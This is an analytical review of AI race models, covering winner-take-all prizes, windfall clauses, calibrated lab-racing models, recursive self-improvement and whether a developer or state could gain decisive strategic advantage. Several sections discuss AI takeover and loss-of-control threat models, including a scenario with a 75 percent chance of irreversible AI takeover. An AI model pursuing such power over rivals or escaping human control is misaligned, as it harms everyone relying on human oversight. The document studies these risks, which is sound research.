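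The two states' interests diverge when one leads. If the Frontrunner leads by 0.2, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, it would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice. If the Laggard pauses, the Frontrunner gains from pausing too, whatever the value of *C*. If the Laggard races, the Frontrunner gains from pausing only once *C* passes 1.4. The Laggard has little to lose and races until *C* reaches 3.6. Between those two values the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The Laggard's threshold rises as the gap widens, but never above about 4.2. With these values of *W* and σ, a mutual moratorium serves both states' interests at any gap if a catastrophe is more than 4.2 times as bad as winning is good.

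This is a real argument against the claim that a moratorium must always go against a state's interest. How far it applies to actual states depends on the inputs, and *W* has the least support. Roussel and colleagues cite work, including some by one of them, that challenges the idea of a decisive winner's advantage. They devote a section to evidence that governments and the public have come to see loss of control as more harmful, which bears on *C*, but offer nothing comparable for *W*.

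In the formula, σ controls how much luck affects who builds superintelligence first. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two chances of winning always add up to 1, so somebody always builds it. The formula would need another term to allow for the chance that nobody succeeds.

The first threshold for level states also depends on the 15 percent figure. In the surveys behind that figure, the median forecast for human extinction was around 5 percent, while in an earlier survey the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. With a 5 percent risk, the threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.9, even though the speed gained from racing shrinks along with the risk.

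Roussel and colleagues, whose preprint has not been peer reviewed, list another simplification that directly affects the prize. Their race stops when one state succeeds, but in reality the loser might carry on and build its own system. That could shrink the winner's advantage and would add a second chance of catastrophe.

### A prize that firms can promise away

A contract might narrow the gap between winning and losing. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI firms commit in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this commitment to the 2013 model. The winner donates a share τ of the prize and keeps the rest. Firms value donated money, but less than money they keep. Donation enmity, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much less. At 0.4, a firm regards the donation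 of the whole prize as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, so it values each donated unit at 0.6 of a unit it keeps.

If developers A and B have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, known to both, and enmity of 1, A's lead of 0.3 lets it choose a safety level of 0.3 without a clause. If both have pledged half the prize, the winner of a safe race keeps 0.5 in profits and gets 0.3 in value from donations it approves of, for a total of 0.8. The loser gets no profits but also values the donations at 0.3. The gap is 0.5, or 62.5 percent of the winner's total, so enmity has in effect fallen from 1 to 0.625. A can therefore raise its safety level to 0.3/0.625, or 0.48.

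Although A gives half the prize away, its expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.8 × 0.48, or about 0.38. B's rises from 0 to 0.14. With a pledge of 80 percent, A can take full precautions, and the payoffs rise to 0.68 for A and 0.48 for B. A gains because a smaller prize that is certain to survive is worth more to it than a larger one that survives only 30 percent of the time.

Firms could also sign before any of them knows who is ahead. Each would then compare its average payoff from racing with its payoff from a full pledge, under which everyone is completely safe and the whole prize goes to good causes. For two firms with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the average payoff from racing is 1/6 when capabilities later become public, so a firm gains from signing unless its donation enmity is above 5/6. In a milder race, with µ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, the limit falls to about 0.4. Firms in a more dangerous race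 can therefore gain from signing even if they care less about the good causes. To prevent free riding, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs.

These gains depend on developers' capabilities being public. If capabilities are private, the 2013 model limits how far lowering enmity can reduce the risk, so even with a pledge of 99 percent, two developers with µ = 1 could still face about a one-third chance of disaster.

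The harder problem is whether the winner would pay. The paper, by Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack, shows that firms rarely want to abandon the clause after learning who is ahead, although the leader may want to weaken it. Once a firm has won, the danger is over and the winner in the model would be better off keeping everything, so something outside the model has to make it pay. Bova and his co-authors acknowledge that a firm with a large enough windfall might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings. They argue that firms have a strong motive to find credible ways to commit, but that doesn't guarantee that such ways exist. The clause is more believable when the prize is ordinary profit under a working legal system than when it is power over rivals and courts, which is where the race would be most dangerous.

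The model also assumes that firms can divide the prize and spend it on other things, which fits profits well but a military advantage badly. At least for profits, the model shows that *e* depends partly on rules that firms set for themselves, so a modeller can't infer it from the technology alone.

### A prize inferred from the speed of the race

In a single-author working paper dated November 2026, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes the speed of the race as given and asks how strongly the prize must be driving it. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft under Gan's direction, and reports having checked all of the output.

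Three labs go through the takeoff period. Each puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one lab also wins a prize. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's total value, so it is worth 3*B*. The winner ends up with 4*B* and the other two with *B* each. On the 2013 scale, where disaster is worth 0 and winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0.25, so the enmity is 0.75.

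A logistic contest over arrival dates decides who gets the prize. Its sensitivity, κ, has the same role as *m*, with the lead measured in months. The rest of the lab's decision depends on what Gan calls the value of a month, the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. A delay lets safety knowledge build up before the dangerous late stages, but it also lengthens the time spent with systems that are already dangerous. In the baseline, the first effect is larger. At a research share of 50 percent, the value of a month is the 0.083 given earlier if all labs delay together.

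A lab that speeds up alone adds only a third of this to the industry's hazard, about 0.028, because it runs one of three projects. It weighs that increase against the gain from arriving a month sooner. Impatience, the preference for money sooner rather than later, accounts for 0.0025 of the gain. The rest has to come from better odds of winning the prize, which must be worth about 0.025 if the lab is to settle on a 50 percent share.

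Multiplying by three puts these figures on the same scale as the 8.3 percent. Impatience together with the harm to other labs that each lab leaves out of its sums then accounts for 0.75 percent, and Gan assigns the remaining 7.5 percent to the contest. In symbols, a racing lab stops speeding up where

value of a month = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

with *N* = 3 labs, a discount rate *r* of 0.25 percent a month and a prize share π of 0.5. Only κ is unknown, and the equation gives 0.075 a month.

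In Gan's model, labs race hard for the prize even though a lead falls well short of guaranteeing it. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time. A lab would need a lead of about 29 months, longer than the whole takeoff, to have a 90 percent chance of beating a single rival.

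Gan then uses κ to work out what would happen under other arrangements. A common rule here means the single research share that is best for the three labs jointly.

| Arrangement | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, contest half as sensitive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
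| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing carries 69 percentage points more risk than the common rule. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of those points, or over 90 percent of the gap. If labs first count all the harm that their own speed causes, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The contest's share depends on the order because the contest and the uncounted harm multiply each other's effects. The average over the two orders is 65 percent.

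One lab acting alone lowers the risk much less. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls only to 57 percent. If it makes a smaller cut, its rivals' response depends on the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than half of the industry's value and speed up if it is less. Gan assumes a share of 0.5, which is exactly the threshold between the two responses.

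Two of the model's assumptions make a delay as long as 69 months look like a small loss to the labs. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so it grows nearly 3,000-fold over that time, which is how research using 0.06 percent of it gets finished. The labs' payoffs also exclude revenue from customers, so waiting reduces them only through a discount rate of 3 percent a year.

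### Where the inputs come from

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed ways for the US government to slow AI development. The post imagines three frontier companies and assessors who estimate a takeoff of 1.5 years at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. A system of risk limits lowers that chance to around 40 percent. Gan also uses the 40 percent and the three companies. The AI Futures Project offered the figures "for the sake of example", said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of aligning AI, and had spent most of a week on the proposals.

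Gan describes the numbers as judgments used for an illustrative scenario. But each of them affects κ, and for some values the fit fails.

The fit fails for takeoffs under about 13 months because the same 75 percent danger is spread over fewer months, which makes each month of exposure worse and hurrying more attractive. The extra exposure offsets 2.6 percent a month of the benefit of delay in an 18-month takeoff and 6.4 percent a month in a 9-month takeoff. A κ fitted to the 9-month case would put labs at the lowest point of their payoff curve, where they could do better by either nearly stopping or racing at full speed. If κ stays at 0.075, labs still race in takeoffs of 9 or 12 months, putting the maximum 95 percent of computing power into research.

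The other failure occurs when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent. At a 10 percent risk, the value of a month is 0.63 percent, which is less than the 0.75 percent that comes from impatience and uncounted harm alone. Labs would then go past 50 percent even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent, which are below this threshold. Gan replies that a forecast for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general forecast, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research also gives 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. But a reader who thinks the survey medians are about right for a full-speed takeoff does not need a prize to explain the race in this model.

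### What a fitted prize can and cannot show

By Gan's calculation, if a month of delay is worth 8.3 percent and labs still put half their computing power into research, then impatience and disregard for other labs' losses are too weak to explain that choice, and something else must be driving it. The calculation also shows that the explanation doesn't require a contest in which a small lead decides the whole outcome.

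The calculation cannot show that a prize accounts for the remaining 7.5 percent. That figure is what is left after subtracting two causes, and the model allows only one more. The payoffs leave out income from customers and rivalry between countries. Labs might also believe that the danger is smaller than 75 percent. In Gan's alternative case, where the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the value of a month at the racing share drops from 8.3 to 1.7 percent, leaving about 1 percent for the contest to explain. By Gan's formula, a year's head start would then multiply a lab's odds by only about 1.1, so the contest would be close to a lottery.

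The fit also can't separate the two parts of "winner-take-all", the size of the prize (π) and the effect of a lead on the odds of winning it (κ), because the equation contains only their product. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value, κ would have to be 0.15, and a year's lead would multiply the odds by 6. If it were three quarters, κ would be 0.05 and the multiplier 1.8. All three versions give a 50 percent research share, so a reader can't tell from the speed of the race which is right.

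Two kinds of data from the AI market, neither of which Gan's calibration uses, could help to choose between them. Records of how many customers each lab gained or lost when it released a model months before or after its rivals would be direct evidence about κ, and estimates of the leading lab's value relative to the others would be evidence about π.

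## Whether features of AI imply that the winner takes all

Race models assume the winner's prize, vary it or fit it to a scenario. Deriving it requires showing that some feature of AI leaves the developer that finishes second with almost nothing. The main attempts start from AI's ability to speed up its own development, the costs of building and selling it, and its military uses. If these attempts fail, one can still argue that developers race because they believe in the prize, whether or not it is real.

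### How a small lead could become a decisive one

I. J. Good's argument that machines could design ever better machines leaves out rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* connects it to a race. In Bostrom's terms, a developer has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead, in technology and otherwise, is enough for "complete world domination". The argument that a small lead could grow into one runs roughly as follows:

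1. AI becomes able to do most of the work of AI research.
2. Better AI does that research faster and so produces still better AI, and progress keeps speeding up. (This step carries the weight.)
3. The first developer to reach this point speeds up before its rivals do.
4. It keeps its discoveries from them while its lead grows.
5. The lead becomes large enough for the developer to decide what everyone else gets.

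Without acceleration, an early start gives little advantage. If a rival follows the same path as the leader, four months behind, the leader's advantage depends on how many times its capability has doubled in the last four months. Capability here must be something that can double, such as effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

| Time the leader's capability takes to double | Doublings in four months | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
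|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.3 | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 1 month | 4 | 16 times |
| 2 weeks | 8.7 | about 400 times |

The rival is four months behind in every row. The factor of 400 also requires the leader to keep doubling every two weeks for the whole four months. If the leader had been doubling every four months and switched to every two weeks only a month ago, it would be between seven and eight times ahead.

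The research organisation Forethought applies the same reasoning to national economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. But AI that can do all kinds of work might let a country turn output into more labour and labour into more output, so that larger economies grow faster. Forethought represents this with the formula

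Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the pace. Take two countries that start at 2 and 1, with k at 0.1 a year. After four years they produce 10 and 1.7. After 4.9 years they produce 100 and just under 2. The smaller country is five years behind throughout, but the ratio between them has gone from 2 to 51. The formula can't hold for long, since the larger country's output becomes infinite in the fifth year, and Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

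Even in this example, the smaller country nearly doubles its output and loses no income, although it loses almost all of its share of total output. Whether the prize is winner-take-all depends on whether the smaller country cares about its share or its income, and on whether the larger country interferes with it.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines that could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain why it might not. Ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, or research may have to wait for something AI can't supply, such as computing power for experiments. They therefore ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if nobody added researchers or chips.

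Their test multiplies three numbers. The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this number is about 1. The second is how much capability improves as algorithms become more efficient. Each time efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7, capability rises by about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third is how much each extra point adds to research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1, which requires each point to increase research effort by more than about 15 percent.

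Cunningham and colleagues put the actual productivity gain at about 9 percent per point. In a survey that Anthropic published in 2026, the company's engineers reported that its AI model Claude had made them about four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. Compounded over 16 points, a gain of 9 percent per point makes engineers about four times as productive, while a gain of 15 percent would have made them more than nine times as productive. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions.

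On this evidence the loop does not yet sustain itself, but small changes to the inputs would reverse the result. The 9 percent is an average, and if the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points was worth 19 percent, above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they list a newer estimate of tenfold growth. If research effort still only triples, the newer estimate lowers the threshold to about 7 percent. If research effort has also been growing faster, as they suspect, the threshold moves back up.

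The developers' own measurements show that AI does more of the research than it used to. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. At Anthropic, the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. But none of these figures measures how much faster research advances with each gain in capability, which is the number Cunningham and colleagues lack. A developer can devote 100 times as much of its computing to AI coding, or merge eight times as much code, without its discoveries speeding up nearly as much.

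An acceleration also has to last. Suppose two processes in AI training use equal amounts of computing power, and AI research cuts the amount one of them needs by a factor of 100. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency only about doubles, and it can hardly improve further until someone improves the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A spurt could put a leader ahead for a while, but not by a factor of 400. A more moderate speed-up would also fall short, since growth at three times today's rate would turn a twofold advantage into an eightfold one. In a 2025 pilot study by the research organisation METR, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent.

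Progress could also accelerate without favouring the leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that improvements shared between organisations can make the whole field's progress self-amplifying even when no organisation's own progress is. In that case, a leader that stopped sharing to protect its lead might lose access to the improvements driving the acceleration.

### Whether the leader could keep its lead

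How widely the gains from AI spread depends on which part of AI development speeds up. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect an intelligence explosion in software alone to concentrate power in one country or company, because a leader can improve software inside its own data centres. They expect the gains to spread across many countries and industries if chips and the factories that make them also have to improve.

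Forethought considers copying the most serious objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. Others can imitate discoveries that the leader has to make itself. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and published a graph of how its performance improved with more computing power at the time of use. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, after copying and improving on American training techniques. When a company sells access to its AI, rivals can also train their own models on its output.

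Trade would spread the technology further. Forethought imagines advanced American AI instructing German workers on how to make robots in German factories, which would leave the robots and much of the know-how in Germany. A government could ban such sales, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to foreign competitors. Forethought tentatively concludes that a country could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, most plausibly as part of a bloc of allies.

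In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that someone could dominate even if progress is gradual. He was responding to the view that other projects would always be only slightly behind the leader and could band together against it. In a later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo called one of the post's key arguments "importantly flawed", explained the flaw, gave an improved version of the argument and updated his overall view.

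One objection to the evidence from copying is that it comes from a period of ordinary progress and may not apply to a rapid acceleration. A short lag could indeed matter far more during an acceleration, because four months means a factor of 2 at one pace of progress and 400 at another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds that a system can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration, so steady progress today doesn't rule one out.

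The other claim is that the lag itself would grow. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human employee needs to know the secrets, so there is nobody to leak them and no job for a human spy to take. The commenter also expects a leader deep in an intelligence explosion to be much harder to hack, and thinks a head start of years would definitely be enough for even a small country to outgrow the rest, and that months might be, provided that others don't attack it or cut off its trade.

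This argument explains why the past might be a poor guide, but it does not cover rivals that learn from products on sale, and a leader may have to sell products to pay for its computing power. The evidence from R1 is also limited, because it concerns models that developers had announced, and a developer may keep a better one private. A four-month lag for one pair of models shows that rivals could catch up quickly in 2024 and 2025, but it doesn't show how quickly they would catch up with a developer that had automated its research and stopped selling its best systems.

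### Costs that favour a few sellers

The argument from costs doesn't need an intelligence explosion:

1. Building a frontier model costs a great deal before it has any customers.
2. Serving one more customer costs little by comparison.
3. The firm with the most customers can therefore charge less per customer, and can use its income and what it learns from users to improve the next model.
4. Smaller rivals can't recover their costs, so they leave the market.
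5. The firm that remains keeps nearly all the value. (This step carries the weight.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model costs $6 billion to develop and $50 a year to run for each customer. To cover its costs in a year, a firm with 60 million customers needs to charge each of them $150, while a firm with 10 million needs to charge $650. The smaller firm will struggle unless it has a better product or patient investors.

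High costs are a strong barrier to leading but a much weaker one to following, because a firm that is willing to be second can avoid some of them more easily. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. A follower that learns which experiments worked can skip many of the failures. Waiting also helps, since the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to about a third each year. Matching a frontier model that takes 900 units of computing power today would take 300 next year and 100 the year after. Meanwhile, the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about four- to fivefold each year. At fourfold growth, the frontier model two years from now would take 14,400 units.

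Having more customers also doesn't guarantee that a developer will have better models. Revenue pays for chips and data, and Cunningham and colleagues think this feedback loop already operates in individual companies. But they note that outside investors supply most of what AI developers spend, so a developer with few customers can stay in the race as long as investors believe it may catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic each expanded their staff two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024, so one firm's growth did not prevent the other's.

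Even in a highly concentrated market, the winner would not take everything. If two firms split the profits 70 to 30, the smaller firm would earn 43 percent as much as the leader. If a disaster would leave both with nothing, enmity would be 0.57 instead of 1. It would be lower still if the people running the firms also cared about surviving a disaster. Customers gain too, so profits are only part of the value. Cunningham and colleagues cite online experiments that asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The results suggest that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than the companies earn from them. Most race models also assume that the winner wins once, whereas a market leader has to keep winning customers with each new AI system.

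None of this makes the market safe. Under the 2013 model's formula for two developers who each know only their own capability, with µ at 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.57 reduces the chance of disaster only from 67 to 58 percent. The argument from costs supports a moderate prize, which in that version of the model still produces most of the danger found at an enmity of 1.

### From a technical lead to power over rivals

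A monopoly still leaves rivals free to do other things. The strongest form of the prize requires a winner that can overpower them, and the argument for it has these steps:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI can design weapons, break into networks and plan operations better than people can.
2. The first to have such AI gains abilities that its rivals can't match.
3. It turns those abilities into working military or political power that can overcome its rivals' defences, before they catch up. (This step carries the weight.)
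4. Its rivals then keep only what it lets them keep.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, prominently states the case for military dominance. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog summary of it, *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, lists drone swarms, new kinds of electromagnetic-pulse weapon and decisive cyber weapons among the possible means. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* names Bostrom and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner among those who have argued that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world.

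The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the RAND Corporation. Fearon argues that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities even if its own army is losing. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. AI could therefore make one country's economy outgrow the rest of the world's without enabling that country to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

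The leader could escape that threat only by destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or by blocking nearly every weapon the rival launched. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. For a first strike, the leader would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at the same time, and it could not rehearse the attack under real conditions. If it had to hit 200 targets and had an independent 99 percent chance of hitting each, it would have only a 13 percent chance of hitting them all. The rival could lower those odds further with decoys. It could also get around a better missile shield by smuggling bombs into the leader's country or delivering them by sea.

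Fearon also explains why a technical lead takes time to become power. An AI system might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, reorganise production and train units to use it. Each stage involves many decisions by people who disagree and don't share all they know. If the leader is only a few months ahead, a rival may have the same design before the leader has built its factories.

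This case has limits. Fearon accepts that AI might help a state seize land from a country without nuclear weapons, or land that a nuclear-armed state cares less about. If only one side had AI that could disable the other's military communications while protecting its own, its conventional forces could gain a large short-run advantage. Fearon also concedes that deterrence could fail if AI could control the minds of leaders or whole populations, though he considers this fanciful. The reasons to doubt a perfect first strike come from what is known about engineering and organisations, which might be a poor guide to AI far beyond human ability.

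Most developers are companies, and a company would start further from dominance. Forethought describes a path in which a company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, then acquires more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world, which has around $400 trillion worth. If the company began with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Forethought had estimated that capital would take about a year to double just after AI matches humans. At that pace, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. Forethought later judged the scenario more plausible, because a company that had gone through a software explosion would have far more capable AI. The company would still have to stop its own government from intervening.

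By this argument, a nuclear-armed state that lost the race would suffer a large but not total loss. It would be weaker and perhaps much poorer than the winner, but could probably still protect its most vital interests. No one has derived a value for enmity from this argument.

### A prize that developers only believe in

The race models don't strictly need any of these arguments to be right. Payoffs in a game represent what the players expect and care about, so a mistaken belief in the prize affects their choices as much as a correct one. The argument then has only three steps:

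1. Developers choose how much safety to give up according to what they believe about the prize.
2. They believe that whoever finishes second will get almost nothing. (This step carries the weight.)
3. They therefore race as they would if it were true.

Both developers can end up being hasty even if only one believes that the winner takes all. In the earlier example with developers A and B, suppose A thinks the loser would keep half the value, while B thinks the winner takes all. B is hasty whatever A does. A would most like both of them to be careful, but if it is sure that B will be hasty, it does better to be hasty too, as in the trust dilemma. A would make the same choice if it were mistaken in thinking that B believed the winner takes all.

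Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. A state that thinks its rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it could attack first, even if AI can't provide that ability. A race could therefore happen even if Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons is correct.

Much public talk fits the belief that the winner takes all. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. President Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes both as signs that many Americans think a race is under way. It also finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the belief may be stronger in the United States.

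Slogans about winning are weak evidence for the models' assumptions, because they rarely include what the loser would get or how that compares with a disaster. A government that wants funding for AI, or a company that wants lighter regulation, has a reason to talk about winning whatever it privately expects. Surveys of researchers are also inconclusive. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But most of these experts don't decide how fast their employers move, and they could expect rapid progress without expecting one developer to capture it.

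Better evidence would come from the people who make the decisions. Internal documents might record what a company's board expects to happen if a rival finishes first. Choices that require a sacrifice would be stronger evidence than speeches, for example if a developer that learned it was falling behind cut its safety testing instead of raising more money. Researchers would still have to rule out other motives, such as impatience for revenue. They would also need to know what each developer thinks the others believe, since a belief of that kind was enough on its own to make A hasty.

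Once the premise takes this form, AI's features no longer support it. Developers who believed in the prize would race, while developers with the same technology who didn't believe in it might not. People would also race for any technology they wrongly thought was decisive. Persuasion could also change the premise without any change in AI. A government convinced by Fearon would have less to fear from coming second, but it could be in A's position if its rival remained unconvinced.

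## The tradeoff between safety and speed

Even a developer certain that the winner takes all has no reason to skimp on safety unless skimping makes it faster. The 2013 model builds in this tradeoff with the score *c* − *s*, and later modellers have tried four other rules. In one, unsafe work goes faster. In another, safety work uses computing power that a developer could have spent on capability. In a third, safe use requires waiting until people understand a technology. In the fourth, safety knowledge builds up with time, so a developer chooses only how fast to move.

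Anyone defending one of these rules has to show that the tradeoff exists and estimate its slope, meaning how much speed a developer gives up for a given reduction in risk. Arguing that the tradeoff exists is much easier, because any safety review takes time, whether a day or a year. The slope matters because the length of the delay affects whether a developer would skip the review, and few would risk a disaster to save a day.

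### A fixed speed penalty

In *To regulate or not*, The Anh Han and three co-authors divide the race into *W* rounds of work. In each round, two developers share an income *b* from their existing products in proportion to their speed. The first to complete all the rounds also wins a prize *B*, which the developers split if they finish together. A safe developer pays a cost *c* every round and needs *W* rounds. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and works *s* times as fast, so it needs only *W*/*s* rounds. But in any round, someone may expose its conduct, and it then loses that round's income. And with probability *p*, a disaster wipes out all its gains but not its rival's.

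The paper's settings for a short race include 100 rounds, a prize of 10,000, an income of 4, a safety cost of 1, a 50 percent chance of exposure and *s* = 1.5. The table shows a developer's average payoff per round, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Disaster risk *p* | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 2 | 121 | 61 |
| 60% | 51 | 2 | 60 | 31 |
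| 90% | 51 | 2 | 15 | 8 |

At a 20 percent risk, the two developers do better if both are unsafe, because they split the same prize in two-thirds of the time. At 60 percent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both choose to be unsafe and get a payoff of 31 each, although each would get 51 if both were safe. At 90 percent, the game is a trust dilemma, because a developer should be safe if its rival is safe, but if its rival is unsafe, it gets 8 by being unsafe too and 2 by being safe.

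To find out which conduct prevails, the paper models a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever has the higher payoff. In such a population, the conduct that does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals is more likely to take over. When the prize dwarfs everything else, a safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, *s* times as quickly, but keeps it only with probability 1 − *p*. Safe conduct therefore prevails if

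1/2 > (1 − *p*)(*s* + *s*/2), which means *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

Developers as a group do better when all of them are safe if

1/2 > (1 − *p*)*s*/2, which means *p* > 1 − 1/*s*

With *s* = 1.5, safe conduct prevails when the risk is above 78 percent, but the group is better off with universal safety whenever the risk is above 33 percent. Between those values, developers cut corners even though they would all be better off if nobody did.

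The size of the speed advantage matters little here. If developing unsafely were only 1 percent faster, both developers would still cut corners, and both would end up worse off, at any risk between 1 and 67 percent. They cut corners because a developer with even a tiny edge wins the whole prize instead of half. This follows from the rule that the faster developer always wins, so the size of the advantage would matter more in a less decisive race.

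In a race of a million rounds, by contrast, the prize is worth only about 0.01 a round, so income from current products decides the outcome. With the other settings unchanged, two safe developers earn about 1 each per round, while two unsafe ones earn about 1.5 × (1 − *p*) because they save the cost of safety. Yet safe conduct has at least a slight edge at every level of risk, because unsafe developers so often lose their income by being found out. When the risk is below one third, this caution lowers the developers' own average payoff, so the paper concludes that policy should encourage risk-taking. The calculation leaves out people outside the race, so the advice doesn't carry over to AI that could harm them.

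The result also depends on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same game on networks where developers compete only with their neighbours. Giving every developer four neighbours changes almost nothing, but when a few developers have many rivals and most have few, unsafe conduct becomes rarer at almost every setting, in both short and long races.

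The case for the speed penalty rests on common sense. *To regulate or not* points out that precautions and ethical approvals take time and effort. Roussel and colleagues, who call safety "a tax on capability", mention ability checks and staged releases. These are good reasons to think that *s* is above 1, but they don't favour 1.5 over 1.05. The rules of Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment gave unsafe moves a 1.5-to-1 advantage, so it tested how people respond to a speed advantage, not whether AI developers have one.

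### A shared budget

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, come closer to deriving the tradeoff from a feature of AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Progress in AI depends heavily on computing power.
2. A system's performance rises with computing power along a regular curve, as many experiments with neural networks have found.
3. Safety also improves with the computing power that a developer spends on it.
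4. Computing power costs money, and a developer can't use the same chips for both purposes at once.
5. The better a developer's system performs, the more likely it is to win.

So, for the same money, a developer that spends more on safety has a lower chance of winning. The model expresses this with two formulas:

performance = constant × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = constant × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

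Safety means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 10 means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to computing power, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance improves. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

Suppose α and β are 0.5, θ is 1 and the constant in the safety formula is 10. If two developers each split 100 units of computing power evenly between safety and performance, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and a 91 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. If one of them instead puts 80 units into safety and 20 into performance, its chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 95 percent and its chance of winning falls to 39 percent. With other exponents, it would gain more or less safety for the same drop in its chance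 of winning.

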